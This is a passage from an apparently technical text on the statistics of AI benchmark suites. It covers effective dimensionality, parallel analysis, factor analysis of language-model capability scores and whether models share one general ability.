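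This number matters when the scores correlate because they share errors. The average of ten AI judges whose mistakes correlate at 0.7 is little more reliable than a single judge. ED instead measures how many directions the models' scores vary in. One measure can rise while the other falls. Two metrics that correlate at −0.5 have an ED of 1.6, but their average is as steady as that of four unrelated metrics, because a high score on one tends to offset a low score on the other.

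### Other ways to count dimensions

The Shannon effective rank is exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each eigenvalue's share of the total, treated as a probability. It gives small eigenvalues more weight than ED does, so it is never lower than ED. Sha and Zhao prefer ED partly for this reason, since an overestimate would make a suite look broader than it is.

Other methods produce whole numbers by counting the large eigenvalues. The Kaiser criterion counts those above 1, on the reasoning that a useful component should carry more variance than a single metric. Some researchers instead count the components needed to reach 80 or 90 per cent of the total variance. The ten metrics that correlate at 0.7 show how little these methods agree:

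| Method | Dimensions in ten metrics at r = 0.7 |
|---|---|
| Kaiser criterion | 1 |
| ED | 1.85 |
| Shannon effective rank | 3.24 |
| Components for 80 per cent of the variance | 4 |
| Components for 90 per cent of the variance | 7 |

The metrics share one common factor, and each also has some variation of its own. The estimates differ because the methods count that separate variation to different degrees, not because any estimate is wrong. A claim that a suite has "four dimensions" therefore means little unless the method is given.

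### The breadth that chance produces

If 20 unrelated metrics had scores from an unlimited number of models, their ED would be 20. With 20 models it would be about 10. Chance alone makes some pairs correlate, and the squared correlation between two unrelated metrics averages 1/(N − 1) in a panel of N models. Putting that into the formula for T metrics gives, to a close approximation,

ED by chance = TN / (T + N)

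Sha and Zhao obtain the same expression from random matrix theory and use it as a baseline. They had results for 134 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software bugs. If the tasks were unrelated, the ED would have been about 106. It was 7.9, so the tasks overlap heavily. But an ED of 9 from 20 metrics and 20 models would be little evidence of overlap, even though it is less than half the number of metrics.

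Small panels thus make suites look narrower than they are. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) found that the participation ratio is highly biased when samples are small. They proposed a corrected estimator and showed on synthetic data that it recovers the true dimensionality. The bias is largest for suites that are truly broad, and it hardly affects a suite of ten metrics that correlate at 0.7.

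A low ED shows that the metrics are not all unrelated, which most people would already expect. It is more useful to know which components are stronger than chance. To find out, an auditor can shuffle each column of the score matrix separately, which keeps each metric's scores but assigns them to models at random, removing any real correlation. After repeating the shuffle hundreds of times, the auditor compares the first real eigenvalue with the 95th percentile of the shuffled first eigenvalues, the second with that of the shuffled second eigenvalues, and so on, and stops counting at the first real eigenvalue that does not exceed its 95th percentile.

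This is a form of parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965 using matrices of random numbers. Horn wanted to correct the Kaiser criterion, which doesn't account for chance pushing some eigenvalues above 1. With 20 unrelated metrics measured on 20 models, the Kaiser criterion would typically give seven or eight components. Braeken and van Assen call parallel analysis the current gold standard among the popular methods in *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion*.

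Del Giudice warns that parallel analysis can also count too few dimensions when the underlying traits are strongly correlated. The eigenvalues have a fixed sum, so a very large first eigenvalue leaves less for the second. The second must still exceed the second eigenvalue from the shuffled data, which is not reduced by a large first eigenvalue.

### Whether components recur

Sha and Zhao applied these checks to BigCodeBench, the coding benchmark with the broadest results in their collection. Its ED was 28.9 across 1,140 tasks and 153 models, but only eight components exceeded the 95th percentile from 100 column shuffles. The first eigenvalue was 12 times the chance level, while the eighth was only 1.03 times, so a slightly different panel might have given seven components.

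A component can beat chance in one panel of models and still depend on which models are in it. Split-half stability tests this by dividing the models at random into two halves, calculating the components in each half and comparing them. Over 50 random splits, the average correlation between halves was 0.86 for BigCodeBench's first component, 0.69 for its second and below 0.5 from the third onward. Sha and Zhao conclude that two or three dimensions are reproducible, though the evidence for the third is weak. The estimate thus falls from 29 to eight and then to about two as the question changes from how varied the results are to which patterns would recur in other models.

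Saturation curves show whether ED would keep rising with more models. Sha and Zhao recalculated ED on panels of different sizes and fitted the curve

ED(n) = ED(∞) × n / (n + h)

where h is the number of models at which ED reaches half its final value. SWE-bench Verified levels off quickly, with a final value of 8.4 and an h of 7. BigCodeBench has a final value of 35.4 and an h of 35. With a panel of 20 models, the curves give about 6 for SWE-bench Verified and 13 for BigCodeBench, so a small panel would hide most of the difference between them.

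In both fits, h is close to the final ED. That is what sampling theory predicts for the covariance version of ED when it is well above 1, because approximately

1/ED(observed) = 1/ED(∞) + 1/n

An auditor can rearrange this formula into a rough correction for panel size. The formula also shows that unrelated tasks follow the same smooth saturation curve, with both constants equal to the number of tasks. The curve therefore shows only whether the panel is large enough and is not proof of real structure.

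### How broad common benchmarks are

*BenchScope*, published in March 2026, is the widest survey of this kind so far. Sha and Zhao calculated ED for 22 benchmarks in eight fields, including coding, reasoning, knowledge and agents, using more than 8,400 model evaluations. They mostly worked with matrices that record whether each model passed each task. The table gives some of their results, with the observed ED also shown as a share of the chance baseline.

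| Benchmark | Tasks or scores × models | ED | Share of chance baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 × 153 | 28.9 | 21% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 × 134 | 7.9 | 8% |
| MMLU-Pro, by question | 12,257 × 47 | 6.8 | 15% |
| LiveBench | 494 × 195 | 5.9 | 4% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, 43 subtasks | 43 × 188 | 4.5 | 13% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, 6 scores | 6 × 4,576 | 1.7 | 28% |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 1,000 × 109 | 1.5 | 2% |

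The rows have different panels of models and different numbers of tasks, so small differences between them mean little. For a fairer comparison, Sha and Zhao cut several matrices to 300 tasks and 50 models. The estimate fell to 19.7 for BigCodeBench and 7.5 for SWE-bench Verified, and stayed at 1.5 for the Berkeley leaderboard. The order is therefore fairly reliable, but the values are not, because they can change with the size of the matrix.

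The Open LLM Leaderboard is the closest of these to a system card, because it reports a few headline scores that are supposed to cover different abilities. Its ED was 1.7 out of a possible 6, and between 1.5 and 2.2 in seven subgroups of models. For MMLU-Pro's 14 subject scores, ED was 1.1. The formula for equal correlations gives the same figure when applied to the average correlation of 0.95: 14 / (1 + 13 × 0.95²) = 1.10.

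MMLU-Pro also shows how much the panel and the level of detail matter. When scored by question, its ED was 6.8 with 47 models and 20.8 with a different set of 118. Sha and Zhao attribute the rise to the additional models, but under the rule above for panel size, the final values would still differ, at about 8 and 25, so the number of models cannot be the whole explanation. The mix of models, or differences in how the two sources ran the test, must also have mattered.

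Counting methods disagree about real benchmarks as much as they do about the artificial example:

| Benchmark | ED | Parallel analysis | Kaiser criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 1.5 | 3 | 8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 6.2 | 3 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.9 | 4 | 27 |
| BigCodeBench | 28.9 | 9 | 43 |

Sha and Zhao clustered the Berkeley leaderboard's 20 categories by how strongly their scores correlated and found seven groups. The largest contains six categories that involve calling several functions, and another contains five that involve long conversations. Seven groups are compatible with an ED of 1.5 because the groups are themselves correlated. Clustering puts the most similar metrics together, even if the resulting groups are also similar to one another.

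### What makes tasks separate models differently

BigCodeBench has the broadest results although it covers one subject, so Sha and Zhao looked for the source of its breadth. They found an ED of about 18 for 100 tasks that all used pandas, a software library for data analysis, and about 19 for 100 tasks spread over seven libraries. Sharing libraries also did little to make two tasks' results more alike. Library overlap, difference in difficulty and solution length together explained only 10.6 per cent of the variation in correlations between tasks.

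Sha and Zhao attribute the rest to the logical demands of each task, such as the type of algorithm and the care needed to interpret the instructions. In SWE-bench, by contrast, almost every task follows the same routine of reading a bug report, finding the code, changing it and testing it. The average absolute correlation between tasks is 0.27 in SWE-bench and 0.13 in BigCodeBench.

This is plausible, but they did not measure logical demands, and the unexplained 89 per cent could have other sources. For example, a model that passes a task on one attempt may fail it on the next, and this random variation also lowers the correlations. The evidence is stronger that changing a task's topic does not by itself make it rank models differently. A developer who tests refusals separately for weapons, drugs and fraud cannot assume that the three scores provide separate information.

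### Full panels and frontier panels

In *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, Wang (2026) compared ED across each whole panel with ED in its top half by average score. This work is separate from Wang and colleagues' study of agent benchmarks. The table also gives the chance baseline and, where Wang reports it, the number of components that exceeded chance.

| Suite | Models | ED | Chance baseline | Components above chance |
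|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, 6 benchmarks | all 458 | 1.88 | 5.9 | 1 |
| | top 229 | 2.86 | 5.8 | – |
| Extended suite, 12 benchmarks | all 295 | 2.11 | 11.5 | 1 |
| | top 148 | 4.80 | 11.1 | 2 |
| LiveBench, 7 tasks | all 37 | 2.63 | 5.9 | – |
| | top 19 | 4.74 | 5.1 | 0 |

Removing the weaker models raises ED every time, because correlations are lower in a panel with a narrower range of ability. A developer's suite with an ED of 2 across all models may therefore distinguish the developer's close competitors in more than two useful ways.

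The whole increase cannot be attributed to hidden breadth, because noise also has more effect among similar models, and selecting models by their average score can itself create trade-offs. The LiveBench result calls for the most caution. Its ED of 4.74 is close to the 5.1 expected from unrelated tasks, and none of its eigenvalues exceeded the chance threshold. Nineteen models are too few to tell whether the seven tasks measure five things or the scores are mostly noise. The extended suite is better evidence of hidden breadth, since a second component appears there that was not detectable in the full panel.

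Wang analysed the same 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard as Sha and Zhao. Wang got an ED of 1.78, and Sha and Zhao got 1.66. For the strongest tenth of the models, Wang got 3.94, while Sha and Zhao got 2.52 for a similar group of 500. The most likely reason for these differences is that Wang uses correlations and Sha and Zhao use covariances. Published EDs are hard to compare unless the papers state which they used.

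The leaderboard suites consist mostly of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge tests. Wang also analysed a more varied set of 31 benchmarks from Epoch AI's collection, which included tests of coding, agents, writing and the use of images. With 49 models, ED was 7.1. This suggests that variety adds dimensions, but that 31 benchmarks still provide far fewer than 31. The estimate is uncertain because most models had not taken most of the tests. Wang filled the gaps with averages, and the largest useful block without gaps contained only four benchmarks and 32 models. Wang calls the estimate "indicative, not definitive". Unusually, ED fell to 5.7 in the top 25 models, but a panel that small would lower ED anyway.

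### How different could two models with equal scores be?

Two models may have the same scores on every benchmark and still differ in ways that none of them detects. Wang tries to set an upper bound on how large such a difference can be. He represents a model's abilities as a solid shape in a space of many dimensions, and each benchmark score as the width of that shape in one direction.

Two shapes can have the same width in every measured direction but different widths in between. The width of a shape of limited size changes only gradually as the direction turns. If a ball of radius R contains both shapes and their scores agree to within ε on every benchmark, their scores in any other direction differ by at most ε plus 2R times the angle to the nearest benchmark. More benchmarks make these angles smaller, but the number needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions, d. Halving the largest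 angle takes about 2^(d − 1) times as many benchmarks, which is four times as many in three dimensions and 16 times as many in five. Wang uses ED as the value of d.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Each model's abilities form a convex shape, which has no dents, and the shape is symmetrical about its centre.
- Scores rise roughly in proportion to the underlying ability. Wang expects safety benchmarks to fit this less well than the capability benchmarks in the study.
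- The benchmarks point in well-spread directions within a space whose number of dimensions is the ED.

The third is doubtful because ED is an equivalent number, not a count of the dimensions that the scores occupy. The bound also covers only directions that some combination of the benchmarks can measure. For an ability that no benchmark measures even partly, the only limit is 2R, the greatest possible difference between two shapes in the ball.

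Wang's numerical bounds are too loose to be useful. For the top half of the Open LLM Leaderboard, R is 5.05, so no two models can differ by more than 10.1, but the calculated bound is 21.2. The bounds for the other two suites also exceed the maximum possible difference. Wang compares the bounds with the small gap between the top two models and concludes that the ranking is indeterminate, but a bound above the maximum is not evidence about any particular ranking.

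Wang also estimates a 38 to 49 per cent chance that the top two models are in the wrong order. According to a proposition in the paper, this is a minimum because such swaps are rarest when hidden abilities vary equally in all directions. But in Wang's simulation, that case produced the most swaps.

In a simpler experiment that needs no geometry, Wang randomly split the extended suite's 12 benchmarks into two sets of six, 500 times, and compared the resulting rankings of the 148 stronger models. In 92 per cent of the splits, different models ranked first in the two sets. Close scores and noise would produce many such differences even if the suite measured only one trait, but first place in this group still depends on the choice of benchmarks.

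### Noise and pass-or-fail scores raise ED

ED does not separate real differences from noise, so it rises when noise weakens the correlations. If ten metrics each have a reliability of 0.7 and every pair has a true correlation of 0.9, the observed correlations are 0.63 and ED rises from 1.21 to 2.19. Metrics that consisted entirely of noise would have the highest ED. A developer could therefore make a suite look broader by running each test on fewer items, so an auditor should check reliabilities before treating a high ED as evidence of breadth.

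Pass-or-fail scores have a similar effect, partly because tasks of different difficulty look less related than they are. Sha and Zhao measured this effect by simulating 500 tasks and 100 models with a known number of traits, from one to 20. ED ranked the simulated benchmarks in nearly the right order by number of traits, but it overestimated that number by a factor of 1.5 to 8, with the largest errors when there were few traits. Parallel analysis gave estimates closer to the true number.

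One remedy is the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that a continuous ability underlies each pass or fail and estimates how strongly those abilities correlate. It roughly halved ED in the benchmarks Sha and Zhao studied, from 29 to about 16 for BigCodeBench and from 8 to about 4 for SWE-bench Verified. Where graded scores exist, using them is simpler and avoids the problem.

### A lone new dimension barely registers

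Sha and Zhao describe ED as an upper bound on breadth because noise and pass-or-fail scores raise it, but this bound does not always hold. ED was 1.6 for the invented table with two unrelated rankings, and for the Berkeley leaderboard it was lower than the result of parallel analysis.

The problem is most serious when a single metric measures something new. Nine metrics that all correlate at 0.8 have an ED of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.64), or 1.47. Add a tenth that is completely unrelated to the others. The squared entries of the matrix now add up to 56.08, so ED is 100/56.08, or 1.78. The suite has gained an entire dimension, and ED has risen by 0.31. (A tenth metric that was like the other nine would have raised it by 0.01.)

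The other methods do no better. The new metric has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, so the Kaiser criterion excludes it. Parallel analysis normally does too, because the second eigenvalue of shuffled data is above 1 in a panel of ordinary size. These methods detect variation that several metrics share, so they miss a metric that is uncorrelated with the rest.

Safety suites are likely to contain such metrics. If nine of a developer's tests measure some form of refusal and one measures whether a model deceives its operators, the deception test could be the most informative of the ten, but removing it would hardly change a summary number. The correlations alone cannot show whether such a metric measures a separate trait or only noise, but the developer can check by repeating the test. If it ranks the models the same way again, it measures a real difference between them. The developer can then add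 a second, differently designed test of the same behaviour. If the two tests correlate at 0.8 with each other and at zero with the other nine, they form a component with an eigenvalue of 1.8, which the developer can distinguish from chance with a large enough panel.

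## Factor analysis and what it has found in capability benchmarks

ED and parallel analysis estimate how many dimensions a score matrix has, but not what those dimensions are. Factor analysis, which psychologists developed for intelligence tests, models each score as the result of a few unobserved traits plus something specific to the test. Researchers have applied it mostly to capability benchmarks. They agree that scores on these benchmarks rise and fall together, but disagree about whether the cause is one general ability, several related abilities, or the way developers build and improve their models.

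### Factors and components

Anyone with the score matrix can calculate a principal component exactly. A factor is a hypothetical cause of the scores. With k factors, the model for a standardized score on test i is

xᵢ = λᵢ₁f₁ + … + λᵢₖfₖ + eᵢ

Each factor f is a trait, and each λ, called a loading, shows how strongly the test depends on that trait. The last term, e, is everything specific to the test, including noise. By assumption, these specific parts are unrelated across tests, so only the factors can make two tests correlate. With one factor, the correlation between tests i and j should be λᵢ × λⱼ, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72.

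Factor analysis and principal component analysis differ most when correlations are weak. If three tests all correlate at 0.3, each loading is √0.3, or 0.55, and the factor accounts for 30 per cent of the variance. But the first eigenvalue is 1.6, so the first component accounts for 53 per cent. A component captures as much variance as possible, so it includes some of what is specific to each test. Kearns points out that principal components amount to a factor model in which the test-specific term, e, is zero, which assumes that no benchmark has quirks of wording or format. For ten tests that correlate at 0.7, the gap is small, with the factor accounting for 70 per cent of the variance and the component for 73 per cent.

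Some published percentages are shares of the total variance, and others are shares of the common variance, which excludes e. The factor in the three-test example accounts for 30 per cent of the total variance but 100 per cent of the common variance.

An exploratory analysis estimates every loading from the data. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which tests depend on which factors, sets the other loadings to zero, and checks whether the resulting model can reproduce the correlations.

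### Reading a loading table

The first factor analysis of language models' abilities was exploratory. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from the HELM collection. They extracted three factors, and these are the loadings for six of the tasks:

| Task | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
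|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA (questions about a story) | 0.86 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| The Pile (predicting the next word) | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 0.45 | −0.13 | 0.64 |
| LSAT (law-school admission questions) | 0.02 | −0.09 | 0.46 |
| BBQ (social bias) | −0.02 | −0.06 | 1.01 |

According to the GSM8K row, a model that is one standard deviation better at reasoning than another, but equal in comprehension and language modelling, is predicted to score 0.96 standard deviations higher on GSM8K. MMLU depends on both comprehension and reasoning. The factors explain only about a fifth of the variance in LSAT scores. BBQ can have a loading of 1.01 because loadings are regression weights when factors are correlated, and these can exceed 1. In a small sample, a loading above 1 can also be a sign of unstable estimates.

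The column headings are the researchers' interpretations. One researcher labelled each task with the ability it mainly seemed to require, and the team then looked at which labels clustered on each factor. They call such interpretations "inherently somewhat subjective", and some tasks did not fit them. For example, two deductive reasoning tasks loaded only weakly on the reasoning factor.

Other researchers have interpreted the same benchmarks differently. In HellaSwag, models choose the most plausible of four continuations of an everyday scene. It loads at 0.88 on the comprehension factor, but Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, classified it as a test of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026), HellaSwag questions dominate a factor named "procedural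 commonsense". TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, loads on reasoning in the HELM analysis and on a separate "misconception resistance" factor in the 2026 analysis. Each of the three factors in the 2026 analysis draws mainly on one benchmark, so the factors may reflect the benchmarks' formats as much as distinct abilities.

Checking which models produce a factor also helps in interpreting it. Of the 29 models, the two largest InstructGPT models have estimated reasoning scores of 3.58 and 3.11. The next model scores 1.04, and 23 of the others score below zero. The two InstructGPT models therefore account for 78 per cent of the variance in those scores. The factor may well represent reasoning, but it could also represent anything else that set these two closely related models apart in 2022.

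### Rotation can turn one ability into two

A set of correlations does not determine a unique set of factors. Suppose there are two mathematics tests and two history tests. Tests in the same subject correlate at 0.65, and tests in different subjects at 0.33. Each row of this table describes those correlations equally well:

| Factors | Loadings of mathematics tests | Loadings of history tests | Correlation between factors |
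|---|---|---|---|
| General ability; mathematics versus history | 0.70, 0.40 | 0.70, −0.40 | 0 |
| Mathematics; history | 0.78, 0.21 | 0.21, 0.78 | 0 |
| Mathematics; history | 0.81, 0 | 0, 0.81 | 0.51 |

With uncorrelated factors, the correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings. In the first row, that gives 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 within a subject and 0.49 − 0.16 = 0.33 between subjects. The two factors in the third row are correlated, so the correlation between tests in different subjects is 0.81 × 0.81 × 0.51 = 0.33. A researcher could add a general ability behind those two factors without changing any prediction.

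Moving from one description to another is called rotation. Researchers usually choose a rotation that gives each test one large loading and several small ones, which makes the factors easier to name. Varimax rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, while oblimin allows them to correlate.

Rotation also spreads the explained variance across the factors. Burnell and colleagues used oblimin rotation, and their three factors explain 33, 31 and 17 per cent of the total variance. The 27 tasks have an average correlation of 0.56, so the first component before rotation must explain at least (1 + 26 × 0.56)/27, or 58 per cent. The three rotated factors are also positively correlated, at 0.22 to 0.51. These percentages, and the paper's finding that capabilities are "not monolithic", are therefore compatible with a large general factor.

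### Does the model fit?

A factor model predicts every correlation in the matrix, so its errors are measurable. A common measure is the root mean square error of approximation:

RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df × (n − 1)))

Here χ² measures the gap between predicted and observed correlations, n is the number of AI models, and df is the number of observed variances and correlations minus the number of values the researcher estimated. An RMSEA of 0 is best. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the factor model fits than a model in which all tests are unrelated, and 1 is best. By the conventions that Kearns cites, a CFI of at least 0.90 and an RMSEA of at most 0.10 are acceptable. The HELM analysis met neither threshold, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26, which the paper attributes to the small sample. Its Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, produced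 a similar set of three factors.

Ilić and Gignac used a much larger panel of 591 models, which remained after they removed near-duplicates from 3,862 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They planned a confirmatory model with four abilities from the theory of human intelligence: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. This model failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. A single-factor model also fitted poorly. Their final model had a general factor behind all 12 tests and a smaller one behind the knowledge and reading tests. It also allowed three pairs of tests, such as European and American history, to correlate for reasons outside the factors.

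That model has a χ² of 250.4 with 44 degrees of freedom, so RMSEA is √(206.4 / (44 × 590)), or 0.089, and CFI is 0.984. The general factor explains 66 per cent of the total variance. The fit is respectable, but the researchers chose this structure after seeing where simpler ones failed, so it is weaker evidence than the same fit from a model chosen in advance.

Flexible statistical models can also fit well for the wrong reasons. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six structures on item-level answers from more than 4,000 AI models on the later version of the leaderboard. They measured each structure's RMSEA and how well it predicted held-out answers. They scored the predictions by AUC, which is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher predicted probability of being correct than an incorrect one does, so guessing would score 0.5.

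| Structure | RMSEA | AUC on unseen answers |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Six correlated abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability acting through six others | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| A general ability plus six unrelated ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general ability plus six correlated ones | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The structure that fits best by RMSEA is among the worst at prediction. Hardy and colleagues prefer a structure with a general ability and six unrelated ones, although a structure in which the general ability acts through the other six does almost as well. When they shuffled the items between benchmarks, the flexible structures still fitted well. Benchmark labels therefore explain only part of how the items group together, and good fit alone does not confirm that the groups are right.

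### Why language models have a larger general factor than people

The 12 tests in the 591-model study correlate at 0.73 on average. Human test scores typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, and their general factor usually explains 40 to 50 per cent of the variance. One reason for the difference is that the models' scores are more reliable, so random error lowers their correlations less. Language models do not get tired, and some of their tests contain thousands of questions. Among the six tests with at most 52 items, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a full human intelligence battery, and included no spatial tasks, for example. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this similarity may have inflated the general factor. They also leave open whether the factor represents intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise acquired through training.

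In 2024, as Kearns describes, Ruan and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on seven benchmark scores for each of 77 models. The first component explained about 80 per cent of the variance, and the first three explained 96.7 per cent. They then used these three components to predict performance on more complex tasks, fitting on weaker models and extrapolating to stronger ones. These "observational scaling laws" predicted performance better than formulas based on model size or training compute.

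Kearns tested whether factors generalize better than components. For each of 19 reasoning tasks, he withheld the scores, estimated abilities from the other 18, fitted a prediction on the weakest 80 per cent of models, and applied it to the strongest 20 per cent. The average squared error was 1.16 for factors, 1.47 for components, and 3.56 for model size alone. Factors did better than components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant. For prediction, the choice between factors and components may matter less than having several benchmark scores.

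### Other causes of a large first factor

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes the statistical finding that one dimension summarizes most scores from the causal claim that a single capacity produces them. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the first can be true without the second. Suppose models vary in a thousand independent skills, and each benchmark draws on a random 70 per cent of them. Any two benchmarks then share about 70 per cent of their skills, so their scores correlate at about 0.7. Factor analysis would find a large general factor even though the models have no general ability.

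Training can create the same pattern. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Developers also know which benchmarks matter, and may work separately on improving each new model's mathematics, code and science. The scores then rise together even if progress in one subject doesn't help with the others.

Release date gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. In Krakauer's data, which cover 19 models on five benchmarks, date explains 47 per cent of the variance in GSM8K scores and 72 per cent in GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. If scores on both tests improved with time and had nothing else in common, they would still correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58. The first component explains 90 per cent of the variance across the five benchmarks, and still explains 77 per cent after a linear time trend is removed from each, so release date explains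 only part of the agreement.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran a similar test on newer models, using the 96 entries on a July 2026 leaderboard that had scores on all 12 benchmarks studied. Each reasoning setting of a model counted as a separate entry. The first factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the common variance, or 59.6 per cent after adjusting for release date. The size of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from −5 to 33 percentage points. Adjusting for date can also remove too much, because if a general ability exists and developers have steadily improved it, part of the time trend is that ability.

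Model size raises the same issue. In a standard factor analysis of 4,395 models, Kearns found that the first factor accounted for 72 per cent of the common variance and rose with parameter count (R² = 0.47). He then fitted a model in which size influences every ability and scores follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The dominant factor split into three, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 per cent, and he concludes that the original factor was a proxy for size. But a version with the curve and no size term gave almost the same split (41, 37 and 14 per cent), so the curve seems to have broken up the factor, rather than the adjustment for size. The correlations between his tasks fell after he adjusted for size, which is better evidence that size contributes to the agreement.

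### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The high rank correlations in Epoch AI's collection, even between benchmarks in different categories, are the group's reason for combining benchmarks into a single number. The resulting Epoch Capabilities Index uses a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. For model m and benchmark b, the predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

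where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α shows how sharply the benchmark separates models. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. With an α of 2, a model one unit more capable should score 88 per cent.

The formula can compare models that have never been tested on the same benchmark. If an old model and a new one each share benchmarks with some model released between them, the overlaps put all three on one scale. This matters because most scores are missing. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

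The method assumes a single ability and does not test whether there is only one. The paper says that one number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities, but defends the assumption as useful. The method's capability estimates explained 85 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete, in human working time. Individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62 per cent. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

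Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found the same pattern using component analysis. The first component has positive weights on all the main benchmarks and explains about half the variance. The second is only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. It has positive weights on tests of computer use and other agentic tasks, and negative weights on tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all Claude models, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness".

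Epoch AI filled missing scores with a weighted average from the five most similar models. That could strengthen the main component, because a model with high scores on its known benchmarks will usually be given high scores on the missing ones. It could also exaggerate the similarity between models from one developer. The link to Anthropic's known focus on agents makes the second component more believable than its statistical significance alone would.

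In 2026, a Bayesian extension of the index replaced the single ability with four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. It also included groups of people as test-takers. Most people can easily solve some abstract puzzles that many models fail, but do poorly on graduate-level science, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both. Four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than one did. However, only 6 per cent of the table's cells had scores, and repeated runs produced different abilities until the researchers added assumptions, for example that new releases in a model family tend to improve.

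### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that AI capabilities are becoming more varied as developers specialize. The evidence comes from four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, a coding test), analysed separately in four periods:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
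| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall from 92 to 64 per cent coincides with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. But with only four models, even four unrelated benchmarks would put roughly 60 per cent of the variance on the first component, so the 64 per cent could reflect either a weaker general factor or too little data to detect one. Recent models also score close together near the top of several of these tests, which by itself lowers correlations. When Krakauer added models one at a time without discarding older ones, the first component's share peaked at 95.5 per cent and ended at 93.3.

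Krakauer also argues that specialization appears once the general component is removed. In the five-benchmark data, seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. This is largely arithmetic, because removing a component with nearly equal weights forces each model's five remaining scores to add up to about zero, so a model that is above expectation on one test must be below it on others. If the remaining scores have equal variance, their correlations must average −1/4.

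The pattern of the remaining correlations is more informative than their average. MATH and GPQA Diamond stay positively correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, which suggests a difference between hard reasoning and routine execution. However, the first correlation fell from 0.92 across eight models in the second period to 0.13 across seven in the third, and with so few models either value could easily be due to chance.

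### General factors in newer and broader tests

Analyses published since mid-2026 still find a dominant first dimension, even with unusual sets of tests. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), the first component explained 80 per cent of the variance in 950 metrics across 14 models, compared with 9 per cent in shuffled data. The typical remaining error was three times the measurement error, so the remaining variance was not just noise, but it was spread across many small components and did not form a second ability.

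*AGC-Bench* (2026) compares 83 models in six domains of creativity, and one factor explains 81.5 per cent of the variance. The factor remains after adjusting for fluid reasoning, so it is not simply general capability. Creativity tests can thus have their own general factor, just as knowledge and mathematics tests can. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) estimates a general trait and a separate one for each exam subject. Most subjects stay close to the general trait, while mathematics and physics depart from it most clearly.

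Zhu's analysis shows that a small second dimension can be useful even when a standard test rejects it. Four of the 12 benchmarks were "economic" ones that imitate paid professional work or tasks for agents. Parallel analysis kept only one factor, so by that test these four did not measure a separate ability. Zhu then withheld each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. The average of the other benchmarks explained 77 per cent of the variance, and three factors explained 81 per cent. The improvement was statistically clear with the best prediction method but reversed with methods based on decision trees. Three factors also improved predictions for most of the non-economic benchmarks, so the extra information was not specific to economic work.

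The two results are compatible because a dimension can be too small to pass parallel analysis and still slightly improve predictions. With 96 entries, a second factor needs an eigenvalue above 1.57 to pass, and the observed value was 0.91.

### One general ability or several

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers pay to improve every ability. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agents did not make its models equally strong at advanced mathematics.

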